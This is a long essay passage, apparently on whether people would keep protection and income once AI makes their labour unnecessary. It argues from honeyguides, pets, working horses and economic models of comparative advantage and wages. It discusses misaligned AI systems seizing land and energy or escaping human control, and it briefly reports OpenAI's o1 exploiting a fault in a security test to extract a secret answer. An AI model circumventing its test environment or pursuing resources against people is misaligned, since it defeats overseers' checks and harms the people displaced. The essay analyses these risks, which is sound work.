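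An animal that people don't need is not always in danger. People have mostly ignored small creatures in places where nobody wants to farm, fish or mine. An animal is in danger when it has no leverage and either occupies something people want or gets in their way. This is only limited comfort for people whose labour is no longer needed, since they too occupy land that others might want.

Dogs and cats are the most hopeful case of animals living under human control. Many owners spend far more on a sick pet than a replacement would cost, so they must value more than its services. Early dogs may even have had something like a bargain with humans, if wolves that scavenged near camps could leave whenever life there got worse. Nobody recorded how that arrangement worked, and it offers little reassurance anyway, because humans later gained control over dogs' food, movement and breeding. Today an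 owner can neuter a dog, sell it or have a vet kill it. Breeders have given some dogs such flat faces that they struggle to breathe, and American shelters still kill several hundred thousand dogs and cats a year. A pet can have a very good life, but that depends almost entirely on its owner.

### The birds that lead people to honey

In parts of Africa, a small brown bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests that it cannot safely open itself. People subdue the bees with smoke, break open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) contrasts honeyguides with the dogs, falcons and cormorants that people have trained to find food. Honeyguides live in the wild, and nobody trains or forces them to help.

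Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), by Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg, reports an experiment on whether the birds recognise this call as an invitation or just respond to any sign of people. BBC News describes the fieldwork in *Wild birds 'come when called' to help hunt honey*. Spottiswoode went with two Yao hunters on 72 walks of 15 minutes each, playing recordings. The team compared the hunting call with words the hunters had shouted, such as their own names, and with the calls of another kind of bird.

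A honeyguide led the group on about 66% of the walks with the hunting call and about 33% of those with other sounds. The call also raised the chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%. Among the other sounds, the hunters' shouts attracted a guide only 25% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 72 walks were divided among three kinds of sound, but the birds clearly took the call as more than a sign that people were nearby.

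A later experiment supports this. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Wood compared the Yao call with the whistle that Hadza hunters use in northern Tanzania. They played recordings of both calls and of hunters shouting names on 77 walks in Mozambique and 75 longer walks in Tanzania.

| Sound | Birds offered to guide in Tanzania | Birds offered to guide in Mozambique |
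|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 82% | 26% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73% |
| Other human shouts | 26% | 50% |

Honeyguides in both the Hadza and Yao areas responded most to the local call. Differences in how well the sounds carried did not explain this, so the birds had probably learned the call. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 bees' nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without it. Spottiswoode and Wood calculate that a Hadza hunter who called for half an hour could expect to find 2.8 nests an hour using the local whistle, but only 1.2 using the Yao call. Grace's claim that trade needs very little shared language looks plausible, since humans and honeyguides both benefit from a partnership that relies on a whistle and some chattering.

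Catching a honeyguide would be pointless, because it has to fly freely to learn where the bees' nests are. It can also refuse to help. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (2022), wax supplements a diet of insects, so the bird can feed itself reasonably well without helping. The partnership therefore resembles the caravan trade in rubber. Honey-hunters treat the bees, however, much as caravans treated villages with cattle. They can take the honey by force, so they smoke out the colony and take it.

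Even so, the hunters show some restraint. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 80 honey-hunters. 73% said they left some comb containing young bees so that the colony would survive, and 91% said they sealed the hole they had made. In this they resemble Olson's settled bandits.

A party that can refuse to cooperate may still get a poor bargain if the other side can make it more desperate. *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions* (2014) found that Hadza hunters got 8–10% of their diet with the help of wild honeyguides, but did not deliberately reward the birds. The hunters hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep the birds hungry, so that they would guide again.

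In Eswatini, by contrast, all 77 hunters who used honeyguides said they left the bird a reward. Over half wanted to encourage it to guide them again, 45% wanted to return the favour, and 30% hoped to avoid being led to something dangerous, such as a snake (some gave more than one reason). Asked what would happen if they left nothing, 79% predicted that the bird would retaliate, usually by leading someone to a dangerous animal. Most of these hunters therefore think a honeyguide can make people feel its resentment, which Hume's creatures could never do.

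*To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) finds that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not to punish them for failing to reward the birds. Two of the hunters in Eswatini suspected that older people used the story to teach boys to reward the birds. Even a false belief in retaliation can therefore restrain people, though it would be weak protection against anyone who could check it. The evidence on rewards also comes only from hunters' accounts of their own behaviour. When Nhlabatsi and colleagues went on a hunt, no honeyguide led them to a nest, so they could not see whether the hunters would reward the bird.

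The partnership between honeyguides and human honey hunters has already disappeared from many parts of Africa. Spottiswoode and Wood list beekeeping, cheaper refined sugar, the growth of towns and the exclusion of people from protected areas as threats to it. Beekeeping and sugar reduce people's need for the bird, much as a machine can reduce an employer's need for a worker. But a honeyguide that loses its human partners can go back to eating insects and still has somewhere to live, unless people also clear the trees, while many human workers have no such fallback.

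Honey hunters in Eswatini still work with honeyguide birds, which suggests that a partnership can outlast most of its economic purpose. Only 15% of the hunters relied significantly on selling honey, and even that figure probably overstates the importance of wild honey, because several of those hunters kept bees. Boys learn to hunt honey while herding cattle, and many men continue for pleasure. Enjoyment and custom have kept the practice going even though sugar is plentiful. But people still want the honey, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when the stronger party wants nothing from the weaker one.

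### Weakness or the lack of agreements?

Matthew Barnett, who expects law and trade to go on protecting humans, argues that people treat animals as they do because animals are outside human society, not because people are more powerful. Animals share no laws or culture with people and cannot make contracts or coordinate meaningfully with them. If power were the whole explanation, he argues, the strong would regularly rob retired people and small nations. His critics reply that they never said power explains everything. In their view, laws that protect the weak developed among people with similar needs and roughly comparable strength, and AI systems might not resemble humans in either respect.

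Hens, like most animals, are both weak and unable to make agreements, so their treatment doesn't show which of the two explains it. The two explanations can be distinguished mainly in cases that involve people, because weaker people can still make agreements. Native American nations signed treaties and still lost most of their land, and slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. The ability to make an agreement was therefore not enough to protect weaker people.

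Barnett could reply that these people were outside the stronger party's legal system, which is the condition he thinks matters. But the stronger party kept them out, and if the strong decide who belongs, belonging depends partly on power. Babies and people with severe dementia support Barnett better, because they show that membership can protect the powerless once they have it. They cannot make contracts, yet courts protect their property because other people regard them as members of society.

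Honeyguides are not part of any human legal system or contract, but honey hunters treat them tolerably because the hunters need something that only a free and cooperative bird can provide. The ability to communicate and the ability to refuse are therefore compatible explanations, since the first makes a bargain possible and the second gives the stronger party a selfish reason to offer one.

Barnett's explanation is the more hopeful one for AI systems, because they learn from human writing, can understand contracts, and would begin in a world that already had courts and property. On Hume's account, these advantages would help only while people could still retaliate against a system that broke the rules. Evidence from animals does not show which explanation is right about AI, because no animal has ever been a partner in a legal system with humans.

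### Kindness and the law

People also treat animals well for reasons other than usefulness and fear. Some people give up meat, and others pay to protect species they will never see. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, when cattle had no political or bargaining power. Germany banned the routine killing of male chicks from 2022, although the chicks had become no more useful. A purely selfish stronger party would not do these things, so these examples support Hume's view that compassion can restrain people even where he thought justice did not apply.

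Compassion for animals has achieved most where people had least to give up. Germany banned the killing of male chicks as hatcheries were learning to identify male embryos inside the egg, which made the ban cheaper to obey. In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act covers many animals in laboratories and zoos but excludes the far more numerous animals raised for food. By the time the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, other oils had replaced whale oil in most uses, and hunters had left few large whales to catch.

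Whales show that being useful is not always safer. Humans wanted their bodies, and the whales could not refuse, so they benefited from becoming less useful. People in forced labour might benefit in the same way if machines replaced them, but workers who sell their labour willingly have more to lose.

Legal protection for animals also lasts only as long as people choose to keep it. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court blocked the completion of a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish a few inches long. The court was willing to protect a fish of no use to anyone, even at considerable expense, but the fish could do nothing when Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year and the reservoir filled. In Tasmania, the government gave the thylacine full legal protection only in July 1936, and the last known one died in a Hobart zoo that September.

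### From animals to people

Humans are the stronger party in every one of these cases, so the cases are all observations of one species. They show that a capable species can treat weaker ones badly without hating them, and can do so for centuries while feeling affection for a favoured few. They cannot show how often powerful beings in general behave this way, so the number of animals killed each year should not be used to estimate the probability that AI systems would harm people.

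Farm animals are also a poor model for what a misaligned AI system might want. Humans keep hens for their eggs, but an AI system would have no obvious use for human bodies once machines could do the work better. The orangutans in the oil-palm forest are a closer comparison, because an AI system might want the land and energy that people use. But unlike the orangutans, who never held title to the forest, people start out owning nearly everything and running the power stations, so an AI system would have to overcome or outbid them first.

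People also have some influence over the goals of AI systems. Chickens had no part in shaping human motives, but AI developers choose how to train their systems and can test the results. In this respect, developers are more like the breeders who turned wolves into dogs. Breeders were fairly successful at producing animals that like people, but they could get rid of a dangerous dog and had thousands of years to correct their mistakes. Developers may have neither advantage with a system more capable than they are. If their training worked, the system might care for people even when it didn't need them, and the human record with other species would then be a poor guide to how it would behave.

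A human elite that commanded obedient AI would at least belong to the same species as its victims, but this may not protect them. People have often found it convenient to regard others as a lower kind of creature, as Hume's remark about Europeans in America suggests.

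## Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Grace thinks people might still be useful in some niches even after AI systems become very powerful. Many economists go further and argue that people will always have something worth selling, even to machines that do everything better. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. If people could always live by trade, automation would weaken their protection much less than the third premise suggests.

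### Hot dogs and buns

The economist David Ricardo made the principle famous in 1817. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

| Country | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
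| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in total. Sylvania needs 30 hours for the hot dogs and 20 for the buns, or 50 in total. If they trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns in 45. Freedonia then gives Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with 30 of both, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

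Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both therefore gain if a hot dog trades for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns, and in the example it trades for 2.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, so Sylvania could still trade at the same rate and save its five hours. Sylvania would keep its comparative advantage however much faster Freedonia became at both. But Freedonia's saving would shrink from an hour to less than four seconds. If shipping the hot dogs and checking their quality took longer than that, Freedonia would stop trading.

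### Upkeep, land and survival

Suppose a Sylvanian works eight hours a day and needs 20 buns a day to stay alive. Working alone, he can make 12. If he makes hot dogs and sells them to Freedonia, he can get 16. Trade makes him better off, but he still starves. Ricardo's theorem does not account for upkeep, so it cannot show that a wage will cover it. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a similar objection, that the principle leaves open how much people earn, how many jobs there are and who gets the gains. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

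The theorem also does not show that a country gains more by trading than by taking. Freedonia gains one hour by trading with Sylvania. If Sylvania's wheat fields would save it three hours, after allowing for the effort of seizing them, a selfish Freedonia would rather take the fields. Yudkowsky gives the European settlement of the Americas as a case in which land could be worth more to the newcomers than its owners' labour. A conqueror who forced everybody to work would still assign jobs by comparative advantage. He would have the Sylvanians make hot dogs, because that division of labour produces the most, and he would keep what they made.

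In Ricardo's model, traders can always refuse a deal and go back to producing for themselves. This option protects people who keep enough land, energy and tools, because they could trade among themselves and live roughly as they do now, however productive machines elsewhere became. People who rent their homes and buy their food do not have this option, and those who do have it can lose it through expropriation.

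Finally, the theorem takes the number of workers as given. Keeping workers alive uses resources, and whoever controls those resources may have a more profitable use for them.

### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky was answering people who think superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines an AI system with aims of its own that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that escapes through the gap is

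πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than one part in two billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs a luxury-goods company, is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everybody who would like it, though he would hardly miss the money.

People could offer the AI system something in exchange for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77, which would work only if Arnault wanted it that much and could not get one more cheaply elsewhere. The AI system would have to value what people made with the sunlight more than what it could make with the same sunlight, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

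The small size of the sum also weakens the argument. In Mohseni's condition for a peaceful arrangement, x is the share of all resources that people need, which here is less than a billionth. If losing people's help or fighting them would reduce the system's output by even a billionth, it would do better to leave the gap. The calculation ends in disaster only if people have practically no leverage and the system does not care about them at all. However, an AI system would have to build a great deal before it could enclose the Sun, and meanwhile people would be using a much larger share of the land and energy within its reach.

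Yudkowsky agrees that concern for people would change the result. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system with the aim of keeping them alive could easily supply that much power, but he does not think developers know how to give a system that aim.

He also assumes that at least one system will want all the energy it can get. If a company's AI settled in the woods with one solar panel, the company would consider that AI a failure and build another. Training a system to solve harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. His example is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found another fault, used it to start the program and had the program print the secret answer.

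Persistence at one task is weak evidence of unlimited ambition. The chess program Stockfish, another of Yudkowsky's examples, fights for every pawn but has never tried to acquire anything outside the game. He also argues, for instance, that a lazy system might build a successor that wasn't lazy, or that a system with a hundred aims would have a use for the whole Sun if just one of them had no limit. These are possible, but nobody has been able to test them on a system powerful enough to matter.

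The calculation does not apply to a human elite, who would themselves want Earth to stay sunlit. They might still want particular land or power supplies that other people need.

### What happened to working horses

Demand for horses had survived several earlier waves of new technology. A horse towing a canal boat can move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, but England still needed horses after the canals opened, because cheaper transport led people to move more goods. The railway destroyed some jobs quickly. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025) reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

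American farms had a record 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, according to the government figures that Olmstead and Rhode (2001) use in *Reshaping the Landscape*. By 1960 they had fewer than 3 million draft animals. The farm news service Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that the number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when the agricultural census counted about 4.1 million horses and mules. The number of horses in towns and mines fell even faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

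The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling in the 1930s. Even so, 53% of farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals. Tractors provided about 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

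Horses were expensive to keep. Each one ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and between 1880 and 1920 working farm animals consumed the crops from about 22% of all harvested land. They also needed daily care. Department of Agriculture estimates imply that this took farmers roughly 60 hours a year per animal around 1920. A tractor used fuel only when it was working.

A horse's price roughly reflected what buyers expected its future work to be worth, minus its upkeep. Adjusted for inflation, that price fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price by the cost of raising a foal to the age of three and call the ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which economists use to judge whether new investment is worthwhile. When the ratio is below one, buying a grown horse costs less than raising one. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the proportion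 of foals among horses by about 7–9%. By 1931 the government was warning that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the number of horses and mules.

A grown horse was worth keeping if its work covered its upkeep, but a foal was worth raising only if its future work would also cover the cost of rearing it. Farmers therefore stopped replacing horses long before they stopped using them, and the average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

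Most horses did not go to the glue factory at first, although writers on AI often say they did. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only about 6% died in federally inspected slaughterhouses. That share later rose but never reached half. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

### How useful work can fall below upkeep

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who has one of each and three acres to plough should have the horse plough one of them. The tractor can then haul an extra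 10 ton-miles for his neighbours.

Suppose hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile and a horse costs 60 cents a day to keep. The horse's ploughing frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles a day, which earns a dollar, so the farmer keeps the horse. As tractors spread, the price of hauling falls to 4 cents a ton-mile. The horse ploughs as well as ever and still has its comparative advantage, but the extra hauling now earns only 40 cents a day. The farmer saves 20 cents a day by getting rid of the horse.

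Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep, since they reduced the demand for feed and the cost of growing it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. A reader of the same essay asked why the value of horses' work had still fallen below the cost of their upkeep. Its author suggested that feed was only part of that cost, and that tractors did little to reduce the cost of stables, vets and the farmer's time. Another reader pointed out that horses may also have become less productive once people rebuilt the roads for cars. People could similarly become less productive in a firm where most of their colleagues were AI systems that worked faster than they could.

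A paper presented at the Hoover Institution uses the fall in horse numbers to argue that neither trade nor competition between superintelligent AI systems would protect people. The comparison has limits, because horses owned nothing and their owners decided whether they lived and bred, whereas people whose wages fall below their upkeep may still have savings, relatives or a vote. Predictions that people would soon follow horses have also failed before. The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison in 1966 and was still warning of rising unemployment in 1982, when the American rate passed 10%. The rate then fell and has mostly stayed far lower. The history of horses shows that useful work can come to earn less than the worker's upkeep, but not when or whether this will happen to people.

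### Would scarce computing power leave work for people?

The economist Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He reasons that, unlike people, AI needs computing power, and as long as computing power is limited, somebody has to decide where to use it.

In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. It is then better to have the human doctor see the patient and use the AI for engineering.

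Readers often object that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more of everything AI can do, so there would always be something better for AI to do than its least valuable jobs. He adds that if average incomes reached millions of dollars a year, people might happily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

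The doctor's pay still depends on the price of computing power. If five of her appointments do as much good as one of the AI's, a patient who cares only about the treatment won't pay her more than a fifth of what the AI appointment costs. When the computing power for an AI appointment costs $2,000, that limit is $400, so she can charge the $200 that her appointment is worth. When it costs $100, she can charge at most $20, and when it costs $5, at most $1. If manufacturers can keep making more chips, competition should push the price of computing power towards what it costs to make and run them, however rich the customers are.

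Smith expects manufacturing to remain difficult, citing a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Recent figures partly support both sides. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. The world workforce is more than three billion, so even though the copies need no sleep, the best AI may stay scarce for some years. But the same memory could run billions of copies of more efficient models, and Epoch AI finds that the price of any given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so a cheap model may soon be able to do work that needs a scarce, expensive one today.

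Smith's argument also requires that AI be limited by something people do not need themselves. He acknowledges that energy is different, because people need it too. If turning more electricity into computing power were easy, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He thinks horses lost a similar competition for urban land and for the human time it took to look after them. He also mentions the Indian famines of the late nineteenth century, which historians think were made worse by growing cash crops for distant buyers.

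He expects most governments to prevent this by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of resources, and he thinks a few owners with robot armies are unlikely to be able to overthrow them. When he republished the essay in 2026, he complained that readers had mistaken a possibility for a guarantee. He now presents it as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. People would depend on those laws for their living as well as on comparative advantage, and the laws would have to survive pressure from the owners of AI or from AI systems with their own aims.

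The simple model also assumes that handing over a task takes no time or effort. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, argues that simplifying assumptions like this one break down in conditions far from those the model was designed for. For example, a small child who offers to cook dinner may need so much supervision that the parent would save time by refusing, even if the child worked for free.

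### Are people better placed than horses?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argued that human work would keep its value even if AI could do every task. Many readers asked why the same reasoning had not saved horses, and he answered them a month later in *What About The Horses?*

His first answer is that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. An AI system that can replace a thousand programmers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute, so people and AI can gain by specialising. Labour economists find that even workers with degrees and workers without them are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

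Specialising would let people produce more, but Tabarrok concedes that this need not raise their pay, since AI could make their products so plentiful that prices fell faster than output rose. His account of horses is also doubtful. Early tractors were much better at ploughing than at cultivating crops, and most farms that owned a tractor in 1940 still used animals too. Horses and tractors were imperfect substitutes for decades, and better tractors gradually took over the jobs that farmers had left to horses.

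A reader of *What About The Horses?* commented that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise, whereas copying an AI worker might take 20 minutes. People would therefore need an advantage over AI large enough to make up for that difference. This matters most for the next generation, because money already spent on raising an adult does not affect whether that person is worth hiring.

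Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new tools such as tractors. Food has become much cheaper, but farmers still make a living because machines let each of them grow far more. If AI speeds up invention and investment, workers should become more productive too.

This depends on which tools improve faster. In a comment, the author of the essay on horse employment sketches a model in which investors can put their capital into equipment for human workers or into robots that need no workers. Let *h* be the annual growth in the productivity of people with their equipment, and *r* the growth in the productivity of robots. If labour's share of income in human production is two thirds, wages grow by approximately

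1.5*h* − 0.5*r*.

In this model, if robots improve by 10% a year and human production by 2%, wages fall by 2% a year, because investors move their money into robots, which leaves workers with less equipment. If human production improves by 4% instead, wages rise by 1% a year. Tabarrok's optimism is therefore justified in the model as long as human production improves more than a third as fast as robots do.

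His last main argument is that people own AI and will spend the profits partly on things that people make, whereas the wealth from tractors mostly went on things horses could not provide. Demand for work that only humans can do might support many jobs. But a few people may own most of the AI, and they might spend their income on land, energy and more machines. If AI systems with aims of their own controlled the wealth, the argument would fail altogether.

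Tabarrok calls his case plausible rather than certain. He would worry if AI's intelligence stopped improving while robots became much better, because machines could then replace many workers without making society much richer. He notes that wages have risen over the past few centuries even though each worker has faced competition from ever more people. The economist Anton Korinek reads that history differently in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so because human labour was the bottleneck. He expects wages to rise until automation passes some threshold and then to fall suddenly. If he is right, rising wages are weak evidence that workers are safe.

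### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett is much less hopeful about people's wages than about their legal protection. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He begins with a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>,

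where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or anything else that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker. Adding AI workers has the same effect as adding people, so it lowers the wage unless something else grows as well.

For illustration, let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1, and hold technology constant.

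| What grows | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour, tenfold | 40% |
| Labour and capital, tenfold | 79% |
| Labour and capital, a thousandfold | 50% |
| Labour and capital, a millionfold | 25% |

Wages fall sharply if AI workers multiply faster than anyone can build factories and railways. If capital keeps up, the shortage of land lowers wages much more slowly, and better technology could easily offset the fall for a long time. With these numbers, doubling A would cancel the effect of a thousandfold expansion. Food might be harder to afford than the table suggests, because growing it takes land, and land would become more expensive.

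Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after such AI arrives. He expects them to fall eventually because technology cannot improve for ever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He notes that population growth kept wages near subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, but they could not stay below it for long because workers would starve and the resulting shortage of labour would push wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor. If they needed less energy than a person to do the same work, employers could pay less than a human needs to live and still have all the workers they wanted.

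In January 2025 Barnett estimated a roughly one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence before 2045, and a roughly two in three chance that they would do so before 2125. These are his personal guesses, not results of the model. They allow for laws that might protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and people's reluctance to trust AI with government and management. He considers comparative advantage fully compatible with such low wages, since people could always find work if they accepted almost nothing for it.

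People whose wages are too low to live on need not be poor if they have other income. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because they also have income from investments. Barnett's earlier essay also lists welfare and charity as sources of income. All of this income depends on other people or institutions respecting a claim, such as a shareholding or a right to a pension. Barnett accepts that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. If his forecast about wages is right, they could not then support themselves by going back to work.

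## Whether automation ends the need for people

If wages fell below what people need to live on, that would suggest employers could manage without most people's work. But others need people too. Rulers need soldiers, shops need customers, and AI systems need people to make their chips. The third premise, that automation can remove the need for people, therefore combines several claims that could come true at different times.

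| What people provide | Who depends on them now | What would end the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers, and governments that tax wages | Machines that do every job more cheaply |
| Spending and savings | Firms that sell to the public, and investors who use its savings | Machine owners who buy from one another and pay for new machines out of profits |
| Force | Rulers, and anyone trying to overthrow them | Machines that fight, guard and arrest on command |
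| Chips, power and repairs | AI systems, and the people who own them | Robots that can build and maintain the whole supply chain |

A human elite could rob the public once it no longer needed human soldiers, even if its hospitals still employed millions of people. An AI system with aims of its own has no obvious need for human customers, but it would depend on chips and electricity from the start.

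### Two tasks that must both be done

Automating three quarters of a person's work can make the rest more valuable. Suppose a house survey takes one hour of inspection and three hours of writing. A surveyor who works eight hours a day can complete two surveys, and at $200 each she brings in $400. If AI then writes the reports for $10 each, she can inspect eight houses a day. Even if the extra surveys push the price down to $100, she brings in $720 a day after paying for the AI.

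She gains only because people want more surveys. If the price fell below $60, she would earn less than before. If people wanted no more surveys than before, a quarter of the surveyors could do all the inspections, and the rest would have to find other work.

Now suppose a drone can inspect a house for $5. Nobody will pay the surveyor more than that, so her eight inspections bring in at most $40 a day. She inspects houses as well as before, but surveys can now be done without her.

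In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo describes the same reversal more generally. He finds that if AI's limited abilities hold automation back, wages for a skill drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that uses it, because the workers have no other task to move to. If computing power is scarce instead, firms automate that task only once the wage equals the cost of the computing power, so there is no sudden drop.

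*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the sudden fall in wages that Korinek expects across the economy as a whole. In their model, wages collapse if machines can do everything, but may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. As in Barnett's model, wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

The number of jobs can change just as abruptly. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that it needs a person until machines do all of them. If machines do a share β of all tasks, and each job's tasks are a random selection, a job with τ core tasks still needs a person with probability 1 − β<sup>τ</sup>.

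| Share of tasks that machines do | One-task jobs that still need a person | Ten-task jobs that still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

Most ten-task jobs survive until machines do nine tenths of all tasks, and most of the remaining jobs disappear soon afterwards. Real jobs fit this pattern less neatly, because the hardest tasks may cluster in a few trades, such as plumbing, and employers can combine the leftover tasks of several jobs into one, as they could with the surveyors. Still, steady employment would be weak evidence that machines were far from replacing people.

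### Paid but not missed

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. His examples include producing energy and keeping order. Other work is *supplementary*. People may value it, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Under these assumptions, firms automate all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

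Comparative advantage does not prevent automation from ending the need for people. If people kept one kind of bottleneck work to themselves, they would produce a fixed amount of it while machines multiplied everything else. The shortage would make it worth using machines for that work too.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from each unit. Let H be 100 and A be 1. When Q is also 100, people earn 100 out of 200, or half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, they still earn 100, but this is now 1% of income. If half of them stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5%. Restrepo thinks today's economy would collapse if half the workforce stopped.

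People in this economy have jobs and wages, but nobody depends on them in the sense defined earlier. An employer who pays a worker exactly what the computing power to do her job would cost loses nothing when she leaves. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that AI would trade with people as people might trade with ants.

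Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, although some workers would lose. A group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much on average. As with Ricardo's traders, the argument holds only if the group still has enough land and energy. Restrepo expects any loss to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own the land.

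Two other papers question whether machines would take over all the bottlenecks. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, points out that tasks requiring movement and touch have been harder to automate than many intellectual ones. The paper shows that if some essential physical work stays too expensive to automate, labour's share of income settles above zero.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed to check what machines produce. Unchecked AI could produce work that only looks useful and gradually damage the economy. Some demand for such checking already exists. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 14% of small businesses said they were now paid to fix AI's output.

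But checking is also a task, and on Restrepo's assumptions AI will learn to do it. People might keep the part that involves accepting legal responsibility, for as long as the law requires a human to do it. An AI system that had escaped human control would not have that reason to employ them.

### Goods that only people can make

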